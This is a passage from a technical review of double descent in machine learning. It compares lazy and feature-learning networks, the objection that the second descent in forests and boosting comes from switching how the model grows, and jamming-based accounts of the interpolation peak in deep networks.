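The small-weight case is also weaker evidence for feature learning than it looks. The neurons turn towards a direction that depends on the labels, so the hidden layer changes substantially. But the second layer is fixed and φ is effectively a straight line, so the output is a linear function of the trained weights. The linear approximation that Chizat and colleagues use to describe lazy training therefore stays accurate throughout training, and the derivatives that serve as features are the raw inputs multiplied by constants.

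All of the proofs for nonlinear networks thus reduce to regression on some set of fixed features:

| Layer trained | Features in the equivalent regression | Where the error becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Second | h random features | h = n |
| First, small starting weights | d raw inputs | d = n |
| First, large starting weights | d × h derivatives | nowhere in this limit |

The rows differ in which weights the training procedure can adjust. Two other analyses of lazy networks support this reading. Montanari and Zhong (2020) proved in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* that once d × h is much larger than n, a lazy two-layer network can fit any labels exactly. Its test error is then close to that of an infinitely wide network, so adding neurons changes the error little.

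Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, separated each layer's derivatives. With the first layer's derivatives alone and no penalty, the error did not depend on the width. With the second layer's alone, they recovered Mei and Montanari's result for random features, including the spike at h = n. With both sets, the error had a small hump at h = n, which grew towards the full spike as they reduced the first layer's contribution. A lazy network that trains both layers can therefore still have a small peak.

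Adlam and Pennington also trained real networks by gradient descent, on 6,000 examples with 750 inputs each. They found a bump near a width of 6,000 and a separate peak near a width of 8, where the total number of weights equals the number of examples. Ba and colleagues' limit excludes the location of this second peak. As n and d grow together, the width at which d × h equals n stays constant, so it approaches zero as a fraction of n.

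A further result shows that linear networks can reveal little about learned features. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) trained all layers of a very wide linear network, of any depth, for one gradient step, then fitted a ridge regression on the features of one layer. The step adds a component aligned with the labels to each layer, and this component is stronger in deeper layers and for larger steps. The fitted predictor equals a constant of at least one times the predictor from ridge regression on the raw inputs. Without a ridge penalty the constant is exactly one, so the learned features and the raw inputs give the same predictions.

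The reason is the same as in the two-layer case. Training adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights, so the fitted weights still lie in the span of those inputs, and only one vector in that span fits the data.

Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that, when inputs vary equally in all directions, no choice of penalty and step size beats the best ridge regression on the raw inputs. Learned features helped when the inputs varied much more in one direction and the labels depended on that direction. Ba and colleagues' setting can show whether a peak disappears, but its data have no such direction to make the learned features useful.

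### Deep linear networks with every layer trained

Training all the layers removes one of these objections, because the output is then no longer linear in the trained weights. In *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022) compared deep linear networks whose hidden layers were frozen with ones whose hidden layers were trained, using normally distributed inputs and a linear target.

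The networks are Bayesian, so they are not trained by gradient descent. The analysis starts with a normal distribution over all the weights, keeps only the settings that fit the training data exactly, and calculates the average error of one setting drawn from those that remain. The frozen model keeps random weights in its hidden layers and fits only the last layer to the data, while the trained model fits every layer. The sizes of the data set, the inputs and the layers again grow in proportion.

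The frozen model's error becomes infinite when the number of examples equals the width of its narrowest hidden layer, provided that this width is less than the number of inputs. This happens even without label noise. Other narrow layers create no additional peaks. In the trained model, narrow layers do not make the error infinite at any width.

Their formulas give the following errors for one hidden layer and half as many examples as inputs, with a signal of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and starting weights on the same scale as the true ones:

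| h/n | Frozen hidden layer | Trained hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 7.75 | 1.37 |
| 1.1 | 8.30 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.33 |

Without label noise, the trained network's error in this case is exactly 1 at every width. These errors are higher than those Ba and colleagues report, partly because a random draw from the weights that fit the data varies more than the minimum-norm solution does.

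Zavatone-Veth and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each model can express. A frozen layer with fewer neurons than inputs discards input directions that the last layer cannot recover. A trained network can in principle put the whole linear function into its first layer and use a single neuron in each later layer, so it can express everything that linear regression can.

The advantage of training the features shrinks quickly as the network gets wider. With n examples and h hidden units, the first correction for finite width is proportional to n/h and is the same in the frozen and trained models, so their errors differ only at order (n/h)². In a network with one hidden layer and h = 10n, with matching scales and no noise, the frozen model's error is higher by only about 1% of the part of the signal that the data leave undetermined.

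### The peak that remains as data are added

Both kinds of deep linear network still show sample-wise double descent when the labels contain noise. The trained network's error becomes infinite when the number of examples equals the number of inputs, at any width and depth. With a hidden layer as wide as the input, and the same signal and noise as in the last table, its error is 1.33 with half as many examples as inputs. The error rises to 2.53 with 0.9 times as many, is 2.50 with 1.1 times as many, and falls to 0.25 with twice as many. Beyond the peak, it equals the error of plain linear regression.

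Feature learning cannot remove this peak when a linear network fits the training data exactly. When n equals d, only one linear function fits the training labels, noise included, so the network must compute that function whatever features its hidden layers learn. Without label noise, that function is the true one, and the peak disappears.

Ba and colleagues' formula for the error with a trained first layer has the same peak. With 200 inputs, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 1/16, it gives an error of 0.56 for 100 examples, 6.2 for 198 and 0.06 for 400. So extra data can still increase the network's error in some ranges, even though that error does not depend on the network's width.

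Gradient descent alone does not remove this peak. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derived the error of deep linear networks as gradient descent trains all their layers from random starting weights. When a network with four hidden layers trained too long on the same examples, its test error could rise and then fall as the data set grew. When each step used fresh examples, larger batches always lowered the test error.

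### Where the proofs stop

Ba and colleagues say their results do not contradict the double descent that others observed in experiments, because the interpolation threshold may lie at widths that are a vanishing fraction of n, outside the limit they analysed. In Belkin and colleagues' digit network, for example, the threshold came at a width of about 50 for 4,000 images. Ba and colleagues' own simulations do not reach that region either. When they trained the first layer, they used 320 examples and ratios d/n and h/n from 0.1 to 3, so even the smallest network had 32 × 32 = 1,024 first-layer weights, more than three times the number of examples.

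The proofs also assume a linear target, normally distributed inputs with no preferred direction, squared loss, one hidden layer, no penalty, and training of only one layer at a time. Ba and colleagues add that the two sizes of starting weights don't cover every case, and that the error could be very different under another scale. They did not analyse the mean-field scaling, which multiplies the network's output by 1/h instead of 1/√h. Neurons move much further during training under that scaling, so it is a more natural place to look for an effect of feature learning.

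Zavatone-Veth and colleagues train every layer, but their method would not extend easily to nonlinear networks. Their calculation relies on the replica method, which is not rigorous, and on an assumption that may fail for networks with trained hidden layers. Numerical checks with 100 inputs agreed well with the formulas. They note that nobody fully understands how errors averaged over all the weights that fit the data relate to the errors of networks trained by gradient descent.

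## The view that the second descent comes from changing how the model grows

Ba and colleagues varied only the width of a network. In some of their 2019 experiments, Belkin and colleagues enlarged forests, boosted trees and small neural networks in one way up to the interpolation threshold and in another way beyond it. Curth and colleagues argue that this switch produced the second descent in trees and boosting, and that linear regression contains a similar switch that is harder to see. They found that when a model grows in only one of these ways, test error follows either a U-shaped curve or an L-shaped curve, which falls and then levels off.

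| Model | Growth up to the threshold | Growth beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | more leaves in one tree | more trees averaged |
| Boosted trees | more boosting rounds | more boosted models averaged |
| Fourier features | more fitted directions | more features, same number of fitted directions |
| Neural network | wider, starting from a smaller network's trained weights | wider, starting from random weights |

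Most of the early evidence that test error peaks in feature-learning models other than neural networks comes from the first two rows, so if the objection holds, that evidence is much weaker.

### Leaves first, then trees

Belkin and colleagues trained random forests on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured model size by the total number of leaves. They started with a single tree and raised the limit on its leaves. A tree stops growing once the examples in each leaf all have the same label, so to increase model size further, they averaged more and more fully grown trees. The trees differ because the algorithm considers only a random 28 of the 784 pixels at each split. Test error fell, rose as the single tree came close to fitting the training data exactly, and fell again as they added trees.

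Curth and colleagues reproduced this curve and then varied the leaf limit and the number of trees separately. The error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as they raised the leaf limit with the number of trees fixed, and it fell and then levelled off as they added trees with the leaf limit fixed. The original double descent plot joins the curve for a single tree with a rising leaf limit to the curve for an increasing number of fully grown trees.

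They also switched to averaging at smaller leaf limits. The error then began to fall at the new switching point, and an early enough switch removed the peak. Some of these models never reached zero training error, so this kind of second descent does not require interpolation. The separate curves had the same shapes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on photographs of house numbers.

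For squared error, the fall after the switch is a matter of arithmetic. Fix the training data and the leaf limit, so that each tree is an independent random draw from the same procedure. If V is the variance of the prediction from one tree to another, averaged over inputs, then an average of B trees has

expected error with B trees = error with infinitely many trees + V/B

If one tree has an expected error of 0.20 and infinitely many have 0.08, then two trees have 0.14 and ten have 0.092. Adding trees can only lower the expected error, whatever the leaf limit and whether or not the trees fit the data exactly. The same formula applies to boosted models that differ only in their random seeds.

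### Total size or average size

Philippe Goulet Coulombe had already objected in *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) that Belkin and colleagues mistook averaging over more trees for adding complexity. He argued that extra trees regularise a forest and that its error descends only once.

Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, proposed measuring a forest's complexity by the average size of its trees instead of their total size. They relied on a learning-theory bound on the gap between training and test error. For a weighted average of models, this bound depends on the weighted average of the models' complexities, so adding trees of the same size doesn't change it.

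They tested this on five tabular datasets with about 15,000 to 45,000 examples each. They trained single trees and forests of 256 trees, raising the leaf limit in steps from 2 to 16,384. The forests' error descended once on four datasets, and the forests overfit slightly on the fifth. The single trees' error followed a U-shaped curve on four datasets. On all five, it eventually reached a plateau, because a tree can't split further once each example has its own leaf.

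Plotting test error against average tree size removes the second descent but does not explain why forests predict well. By Buschjäger and Morik's measure, the forests were more complex than the single trees on four of the five datasets, yet they had lower test error. The researchers also relabelled noisy copies of the training data with an overfitted tree's predictions and trained a forest on them, and the forest still did not overfit. A single tree did overfit when trained in the same way on a good forest's predictions. Buschjäger and Morik concluded that the training algorithm matters more than the complexity of the model it produces.

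### Why a tree's error does not explode

The rise before the switch also differs from the peak in linear regression. A regression tree predicts the average label of the training examples in the leaf that the new input reaches, so it never divides by a singular value close to zero.

If the leaf holds m examples and the label noise has variance σ², the noise in the prediction has variance σ²/m, which is largest when m = 1, where it equals σ². A forest's prediction is also a weighted average of labels, with positive weights that add up to one. Its noise variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which also cannot exceed σ². If four fully grown trees each send the new input to a different training example, the variance is σ²/4.

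This calculation treats the leaves as given, but the algorithm chooses the splits using the noisy labels. Curth and colleagues point out that the variance formula therefore does not hold exactly for trees. A looser bound always holds, because a tree's prediction is an average of training labels and so lies between the smallest and the largest of them. In linear regression at p = n, the prediction can be arbitrarily far outside that range.

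Goulet Coulombe adds a reason based on the order of fitting. Least squares re-estimates every weight whenever a feature enters the model, so a useless feature can spoil the weights on useful ones. A tree algorithm is greedy, meaning that it does not revise earlier splits, so later splits that fit only noise cannot undo them. Averaging many randomised trees then cancels much of what those later splits add. He illustrated this with a linear model that had 100 examples, 10 useful features and a growing number of useless ones. He fitted it both by least squares and greedily, averaging many fits of each kind. Past the interpolation threshold, the least-squares average had an error orders of magnitude higher than the greedy average.

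The bound on a tree's error depends on the loss. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained forests on 10,000 MNIST images, again growing one tree first and then adding others. They measured cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, and found a pronounced peak around the point where they switched from growing the first tree to adding more. A fully grown tree gives each class a probability of 0 or 1, so the cross-entropy of a wrong answer would be infinite. Cheng and Spiegel replaced zero probabilities with 10⁻¹², which makes the loss about 27.6 for each mistake. If a second tree gets the same image right, the average probability is one half and the loss drops to 0.69. Much of the height of such a peak therefore comes from the loss function, and the loss again starts to fall when averaging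 begins.

### Rounds first, then averages of boosted models

Each round of gradient boosting adds one small tree, after multiplying its predictions by a learning rate. Belkin and colleagues used trees with at most 10 leaves and a high learning rate of 0.85 so that the model would fit the data quickly. They added rounds until the training error was close to zero, then averaged several boosted models with different random seeds.

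Curth and colleagues again varied the two steps separately. Test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as they added rounds with the number of averaged models fixed, and it fell as they averaged more models with the number of rounds fixed. Changing the point at which they switched from adding rounds to averaging more models moved or removed the peak, as it had for forests.

Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, repeated the test on a medical problem, predicting from 500 tuberculosis genomes whether the bacteria resist the drug isoniazid, and found double descent only on the joined axis. The squared error of a single boosted model was 0.123 after 10 rounds and 0.134 after 200 on the genomes, and 0.094 and 0.147 on synthetic data. With 50 rounds, averaging 20 models instead of using one cut the error on the genomes from 0.108 to 0.042. A single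 tree had its lowest error, 0.107, at 20 leaves, compared with 0.137 at 2 leaves and 0.194 at 500.

The shapes of these curves agree with those of Curth and colleagues, but the values are less reliable. Comesaña Cimadevila reports an error of 0.134 for one boosted model with 200 rounds in the separate sweep, but 0.081 for what appears to be the same model in the joined sweep. The sweeps also stop at 200 rounds, so they could not detect a second descent in a much longer run.

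### How boosting can amplify noise

Boosting lacks the guarantee that a single tree has, because a sum of trees fitted to errors may not be an average of the training labels. Suppose the training examples are three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0), with labels 1, 1 and 0, and the new input is the fourth corner, (0, 1). Each tree makes one split, and the learning rate is 1.

The first tree splits on the first coordinate. It predicts 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right, which leaves errors of 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The second tree splits on the second coordinate and adds 0.5 to every prediction at the top. The prediction for the new input is then 1.5, which is higher than any training label. With further rounds it approaches 2, which is y₁ + y₂ − y₃ in terms of the labels. This limit has three times the noise variance of one label.

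Kanoh (2026), in *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling*, describes the general case. He considers trees whose splits are random and do not depend on the errors. On average, a round of boosting with learning rate η then changes the predictions on the training examples by

η × (K/n) × (current errors)

K is an n × n matrix that measures how often two training examples fall in the same leaf and how small that leaf is. Its entries depend on the inputs and on the available splits. Boosting until convergence without a penalty in effect inverts K. Label noise in a direction where K has a very small eigenvalue then causes a large error on new inputs, as in least squares.

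The same update formula shows what a small learning rate does, which is called shrinkage. Let μ be an eigenvalue of K/n. After t rounds, boosting has multiplied the part of the labels in that direction by

(1 − (1 − ημ)ᵗ)/μ

With unlimited rounds this factor becomes 1/μ, which grows without bound as μ approaches zero, but after t rounds it cannot exceed η × t. A hundred rounds multiply the noise by at most 10 at a learning rate of 0.1 and by at most 85 at 0.85. Shrinkage therefore limits the noise when the number of rounds is fixed, but enough extra rounds remove this protection. When Belkin and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.1, their double descent curve became less apparent, which they attributed to this regularising effect.

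### A peak in boosting along one axis

Kanoh also found a way to enlarge a boosted model without switching methods. Boosting software divides the range of each input into bins and places splits only at the borders between them. Adding borders enlarges the set of possible leaves without changing the depth of the trees, the learning rate or the number of rounds.

A leaf acts as a feature, so the number of borders plays a role similar to the width of a network. With d inputs, C borders for each input and trees of depth 2, the possible leaves span at most

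1 + dC + (d(d − 1)/2) × C²

independent features. With 8 inputs, this is 741 for C = 5 and 1,057 for C = 6. A model trained on 1,000 examples could therefore cross the threshold at about six borders per input. The true crossing may come later, since some of the possible leaves contain no training examples and others duplicate one another.

Kanoh's main experiments used California house prices with 8 inputs, 1,000 training examples, trees of depth 2, a learning rate of 0.3 and up to a million rounds. Test error peaked at an intermediate number of borders and then fell. The peak occurred where the rank of K was approaching the number of examples and very small eigenvalues had appeared. Deeper trees needed fewer borders to reach this regime, larger training sets needed more, and label noise made the peak more pronounced. Kanoh found peaks in the boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.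 A random forest improved steadily over the same range of borders, as expected from a model that only averages labels.

These results don't affect the criticism of the 2019 boosting plot, which did join two axes, but they contradict the stronger claim that boosting has a second descent only where the experimenter switches methods. The calculation with K is an approximation, because ordinary boosting chooses its splits from the current errors, so K changes from round to round. The peaks in standard libraries suggest that the mechanism still operates when K changes. However, a million rounds is far more than most users would run, and the amplification is limited to η × t, which suggests that short runs would show a much smaller peak.

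### The hidden switch in linear regression

Curth and colleagues found two axes in Belkin and colleagues' experiment with random Fourier features, which seems to have only one, the number of features p. They did so by rewriting the minimum-norm solution. When p is larger than n, the minimum-norm weights are a combination of only n directions, the v₁, …, v_n of the singular value decomposition. One can therefore replace each input's p features with its n positions along these directions, fit n weights by ordinary least squares, and get the same predictions as the minimum-norm solution for every input.

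For example, suppose the only training example has feature values (1, 1) and label 2. The only direction in the training data is then (0.707, 0.707), and the example's position along it is 1.414. The model needs a weight of 1.414 on this direction to predict 2. A new input (3, 1) has position 2.828, so the prediction is 4. The minimum-norm weights on the original features are (1, 1), which also give 3 + 1 = 4, so the model has fitted only one number even though it has two features.

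Below the threshold, each new feature adds a weight to fit. Beyond it, the number of fitted weights stays at n, and each extra feature only changes the n directions, which are chosen without using the labels. Curth and colleagues describe the features beyond the first n as a way to build a richer basis for a model of fixed size.

The experiments used principal component regression with k components, so that k and the number of excess features could be varied separately. When the number of excess features was fixed, test error followed a U-shaped curve as k grew, and when k was fixed, it fell as excess features were added. Changing the point at which k stopped growing and excess features were added instead could move the peak, remove it or produce several peaks. Excess features also raised the small singular values most, which agrees with the usual explanation of the second descent.

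Adding features beyond n doesn't change predictions at the training inputs, because every interpolating model reproduces the training labels there. If error is measured on fresh labels at those same inputs, it averages 2σ² at every size past the threshold, with σ² from the noise in the old labels and σ² from the noise in the new ones. Curth and colleagues proved that a second descent beyond the threshold is therefore impossible when error is measured this way. Much of the early statistical literature did so, which may help explain why statisticians did not report the pattern sooner.

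### Whether the switch is a choice

The decomposition of linear regression is correct, but it is a weaker objection than the one about trees. In a forest, averaging can begin at any leaf limit, and Belkin and colleagues chose to begin at the threshold. In linear regression, the change at p = n happens without anyone choosing it. Gradient descent from zero gives the ordinary least-squares solution when p is below n and the minimum-norm solution when p is above n, and so does ridge regression with a vanishing penalty. The number of fitted directions stops growing at n because there are only n examples.

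Anyone who widens a random-feature model and fits it without a penalty will therefore follow the joined path and see the peak. Curth and colleagues had to change the method to move the peak, by discarding directions that least squares would have used. Their analysis shows that the raw number of weights is a poor guide to what the model fits, but not that the peak is an artefact of the plot. It also raises the question of whether a better measure of size would remove the peak.

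The fitting rule does affect test error beyond the threshold. Sa-Couto and colleagues fitted random ReLU features to 3,000 MNIST images, with a tiny penalty that pulled the weights towards a chosen point. When the point was the origin, this gave nearly the minimum-norm solution and the usual double descent. When they moved the point away from the origin, the models still fitted the data, but their weight vectors were longer and their test error beyond the threshold was worse. When the point was far enough away, the second descent disappeared. The features and the number of weights were the same in each case, so growing the model beyond the threshold helps only if the fitting procedure favours short weight vectors.

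### Networks that inherit their weights

Belkin and colleagues made a more deliberate switch in their neural-network experiment by setting the starting weights differently below and beyond the threshold. Small networks are sensitive to their starting weights, and a larger one can end training with a higher training error than a smaller one. To avoid this, they started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller network and gave random weights only to the added neurons. Beyond the threshold, they started every network from random weights.

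Other parts of the procedure changed at the same point. Below the threshold, the step size shrank by 10% after every 500 epochs, and training stopped after 6,000 epochs, or earlier if the network classified every training image correctly. Above it, the step size was constant and training always lasted 6,000 epochs.

Sa-Couto and colleagues tested the effect of reusing weights on 4,200 MNIST images. With ten classes, the theoretical threshold is 42,000 weights, or a width of about 53. When they reused weights at every size, the error kept rising past the threshold, with no second descent. They also tried three different sizes at which to stop reusing weights, and each time the error dropped at that size, regardless of where the threshold was.

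They attribute the drop to training time. A network that inherits its weights also inherits the training of all the smaller networks before it, so its weights have had longer to grow. By comparison, a network with fresh weights has stopped early, which works like a penalty on large weights. When they gave every network small random starting weights and stopped training early, the error tended to fall as the networks got larger.

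These experiments show that reusing weights can create a second descent at a point unrelated to interpolation, but not that it created all of the second descent reported in 2019. Belkin and colleagues had also trained MNIST networks of every size from random weights. The results varied much more from run to run and the training error no longer fell steadily, but they reported that double descent was "still clearly discernible". They describe this control as changing only the starting weights, so the step size and stopping rule may still have differed on the two sides of the threshold.

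Later experiments on deeper networks avoid the problem by training every width from scratch, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Cheng and Spiegel did the same with 13 widths of a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels replaced by random ones. Each network started from random weights and trained for 200,000 steps with the same step-size schedule. Test error still peaked near the interpolation threshold. Curth and colleagues had limited their claim to models other than deep networks, and left open whether growing a deep network also combines two kinds of change.

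## The view that networks which learn features peak too

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the peak in test error to interpolation itself. In their view, a training procedure that can only just fit its data will predict badly whether the features are fixed or learned, and training the hidden layers mainly changes the model size at which this happens. Ba and colleagues' theorems are compatible with this view because they don't cover the narrow networks in which the interpolation threshold may lie.

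### Each training example as a constraint

The theory of where the threshold lies comes from physics and does not require the features to be fixed. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, studied networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of the output f(x). They used a form of the hinge loss, which is zero for an example when y × f(x) is at least 1 and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. Each training example imposes one constraint, y × f(x) ≥ 1, and the network fits the data when it meets all of them.

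Their analysis borrows from jamming, the transition in which loose grains lock into a rigid pile as their density rises. Below a critical density, the grains can move apart until none overlap, but above it some overlaps remain. An unmet constraint in a network corresponds to an overlap, and adding examples or removing weights corresponds to raising the density.

A counting argument puts an upper bound on the size a network needs to avoid the jammed state. Suppose that training a network with N weights has stopped at a minimum where m constraints remain unmet. At a minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. Its curvature is given by the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, which is the sum of two parts. In the first part, each unmet constraint adds upward curvature along a single direction, which leaves at least N − m directions flat. The second part comes from the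 curvature of the output f, and it bends the loss downwards along some fraction c of the N directions. If cN is larger than m, some direction is flat in the first part and bends downwards in the second, so the point is not a minimum. Training can therefore get stuck only if m is at least cN. Since m cannot exceed the number of examples n, a network with more than n/c weights should fit them all.

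Spigler and colleagues measured c at about 0.43 for networks with the smooth tanh function, so the threshold is at most about 2.3 weights per example. For ReLU networks, c is one half, but the kinks in the ReLU can hold training in place along a further 21–25% of directions, which raises the limit to four weights per example. The argument assumes that c stays above zero as networks grow, so it is not a full proof.

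In experiments with random labels, the threshold grew in proportion to n, and depth made little difference. Networks trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits needed far fewer weights, and the number needed grew more slowly than n. The researchers then trained networks with five hidden layers on three amounts of MNIST data. Test error at the end of training peaked at the threshold each time, and the peaks lined up once the researchers divided each network's size by the threshold size for that amount of data. The peak disappeared when they recorded the lowest test error reached during training.

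In this argument, N counts only the weights that have an independent effect on the output. If φ is a straight line, a network with d inputs has at most d + 1 of these at any width, so widening it cannot move it past the threshold. This explains why the test error of Ba and colleagues' linear networks peaked as data were added but not as the networks grew wider.

### Why the output grows near the threshold

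In least squares, the weights become very large at p = n. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, a review of the jamming work, give a similar argument for classifiers. Suppose the overall size of the network's output is held at 1. At the threshold, the network can classify every training example correctly, but with no margin. Slightly larger networks can achieve a small margin that grows in proportion to the number of extra weights. To reach the margin of 1 needed for zero hinge loss, a network must multiply its output by the inverse of this small margin.

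For example, suppose each extra weight adds 0.001 to the margin. A network with 100 more weights than the threshold must multiply its output by 10, and one with only 10 more than the threshold must multiply it by 100. The physicists' measured outputs were consistent with this inverse law.

Scaling an output leaves its sign unchanged, so large outputs alone would not cause wrong classifications. The learned functions also varied most between random starting weights near the threshold. When Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks, the peak vanished, much as it shrinks for averaged random-feature models. Single networks, both lazy and feature-learning, peaked at each scale of starting weights the team plotted.

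### Where the threshold lies when every weight is trained

Training the first layer can move the threshold a long way. The network that Belkin and colleagues trained on 4,000 MNIST images had its threshold at about 40,000 weights. At a width of H, it had 795H + 10 adjustable weights. Freezing the first layer would leave only the 10 × (H + 1) weights of the second layer adjustable.

| Width H | Adjustable weights, both layers trained | Adjustable weights, first layer frozen |
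|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11,935 | 160 |
| 50 | 39,760 | 510 |
| 400 | 318,010 | 4,010 |
| 4,000 | 3,180,010 | 40,010 |

The same count of 40,000 applies in both columns, which puts the two thresholds at widths of about 50 and 4,000.

Scaled to this task, the widths in Ba and colleagues' simulations would start at 400 neurons, where the fully trained network already has about eight times the weights it needs. Both views predict a flat curve from that width on, so the simulations cannot show which is right.

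The figure of 40,000 depends on the loss. Squared loss requires all ten outputs to match their targets, while correct classification only requires the right output to be the largest. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images with cross-entropy, and the training error approached zero at about 15 neurons, or roughly three weights per image. The training error is therefore a better guide to where the peak will be than a weight count.

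### Peaks in deep networks

Nakkiran and colleagues' definition of effective model complexity incorporates this advice by measuring how many examples a training procedure can actually fit. Their experiments are the main evidence that the peak moves with the threshold in deep networks.

"Deep Double Descent" scaled a ResNet18 by giving its four groups of layers k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, where k = 64 is the standard network. It scaled a five-layer convolutional network the same way and enlarged translation transformers by widening the vectors that represent each word. Most of the image networks trained without weight decay or other explicit penalties. Some trained for 500,000 steps with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Others trained for 4,000 epochs with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

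The most persuasive result is that the peak moved with the threshold. Adding label noise, training examples or data augmentation (here, random crops and mirror images of the photographs) makes a training set harder to fit, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that each shifted the peak towards wider networks. A peak caused by some peculiarity of a particular width would not move this way. The researchers also varied only the strength of weight decay, from 0 to 0.1, in ResNet18s trained with 20% label noise, and test error showed much the same double descent as weight decay changed.

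"Deep Double Descent" suggests that, as in least squares, a network at the interpolation threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, so a few wrong labels damage its predictions everywhere, while larger networks can fit those labels with less harm. In support, it reports that taking a vote among five ResNet18s, each trained with its own random label errors, helped most near the threshold.

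Their general hypothesis is harder to test than these results suggest. The hypothesis is that extra complexity helps when the effective model complexity is well below or well above n, and "might decrease or increase the test error" in between, so a plateau fits it as well as a peak does. It also gives no rule for how wide the middle region is, and counting 10% training error as "close to zero" was a working convention.

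### Peaks without added label noise

Label noise enlarges the peak, so the runs with clean labels are a stricter test. The table gives their results for model-wise double descent.

| Data | Network and training method | Added label noise | Test error near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | none | plateau |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 5–20% | peak |
| CIFAR-10 | five-layer convolutional, SGD | none | no peak |
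| CIFAR-10 | five-layer convolutional, SGD | 10–20% | peak |
| CIFAR-10 | five-layer convolutional, Adam | none | peak |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet18, Adam | none to 20% | peak |
| CIFAR-100 | five-layer convolutional, SGD | none | peak |
| Translation | transformer, Adam | none | peak |

The peak does not need added label noise, but on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, whether it appears can depend on the training method. In a later summary of the work, Nakkiran and colleagues described the peak with clean labels as smaller and "easy to miss". Gu and colleagues did see a peak on clean CIFAR-10 when they trained similar five-layer networks with SGD for only 200 epochs.

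Nakkiran and colleagues think that noise matters only because it makes the labels harder for the model to represent. In their thought experiment, a fixed but very complicated rule changes some labels. A perfect classifier could learn the rule, so in principle the task is no noisier, but a network that cannot represent the rule would behave as if the changes were random. Similarly, in Mei and Montanari's random-feature model, the part of the target that the model cannot learn acts like noise. On this account, test error on CIFAR-100 peaks with clean labels because the task is harder than CIFAR-10.

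Stopping training at the best moment removed most of the peaks, but the test error of ResNet18 on clean CIFAR-100 still rose and fell as the width grew.

These experiments show that a peak can occur even when all the layers are trained. They don't show how much feature learning affects the peak's height, because Nakkiran and colleagues did not measure how much the hidden layers changed during training or train matching networks with frozen layers. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) places the double descent curve of a ResNet-18 beside that of a linear model and argues that the phenomenon is hardly specific to deep learning. The resemblance makes a common cause plausible but doesn't establish one.

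### A lower bound for networks of finite width

Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, looked for the common cause with a mathematical analysis that does not assume a very wide network or a particular architecture.

They ask what happens when one new example joins the n training examples. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new example, and H the Hessian of the training loss at the trained weights. To a first approximation, retraining shifts the weights by −H⁻¹g/(n + 1), which lowers the loss on the new example by gᵀH⁻¹g/(n + 1). Before the shift, the loss on this example was a test loss. Afterwards the network has trained on the example, and if it interpolates, the loss is close to zero. Averaged over new examples, the test loss is therefore about

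average of gᵀH⁻¹g / (n + 1)

The inverse of H makes this large when H has a small eigenvalue. To handle directions in which H is exactly zero, Singh and colleagues add a tiny ridge penalty and let it shrink to zero. For a network with one output, they prove that the test loss is at least a constant divided by (n + 1)λ, where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of H. The constant depends on the errors on new examples, so label noise raises it.

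With squared loss and a perfect fit, H is the average over training examples of zzᵀ, where z contains the derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights. These derivatives play the role of the features in least squares, and λ is the square of the smallest nonzero singular value of their matrix, divided by n. In least squares with random features, that singular value is close to |√n − √p|. The bound for networks has almost the same form. Its denominator contains (√n − C√N)² for some constant C, so it becomes infinite at a fixed ratio of weights to examples.

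This extends the fixed-feature mechanism to a trained network by assuming that training changes the smallest nonzero eigenvalue by no more than a constant factor. Singh and colleagues need this assumption because random matrix theory describes the derivatives at the random starting weights, not after training. The assumption is weaker than lazy training because it allows the weights to move. They justify it with an inequality that limits the absolute change in an eigenvalue, but near the threshold the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is almost zero, so a small absolute change can be a large proportional one. The proof therefore can't rule out that feature learning flattens the peak by raising this eigenvalue, because it assumes that this doesn't happen.

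They checked this assumption only on small networks, because computing an exact Hessian takes far more computation as networks grow. They trained ReLU networks with two and three layers on a compact but harder variant of MNIST. During training, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue stayed close to its starting value, as they had assumed. Across network sizes, it fell towards zero at about the size where the test loss peaked, when the number of weights equalled the number of training examples times the number of classes.

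With cross-entropy, however, the test loss peaked where the number of weights was close to the number of examples, with no multiplication by the number of classes, and the whole Hessian shrank towards zero there. The test error, the share of wrong classifications, rose only slightly in the same networks, so a peak that is clear in the loss can be faint in the classification error.

### Mislabelled examples in the hidden layer

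If the peak comes from fitting wrong labels, wider networks must fit them with less harm to test accuracy. Gu and colleagues proposed that wider networks isolate the mislabelled examples among correctly labelled ones of the same true class. A new image then resembles many correctly labelled examples and only one mislabelled one.

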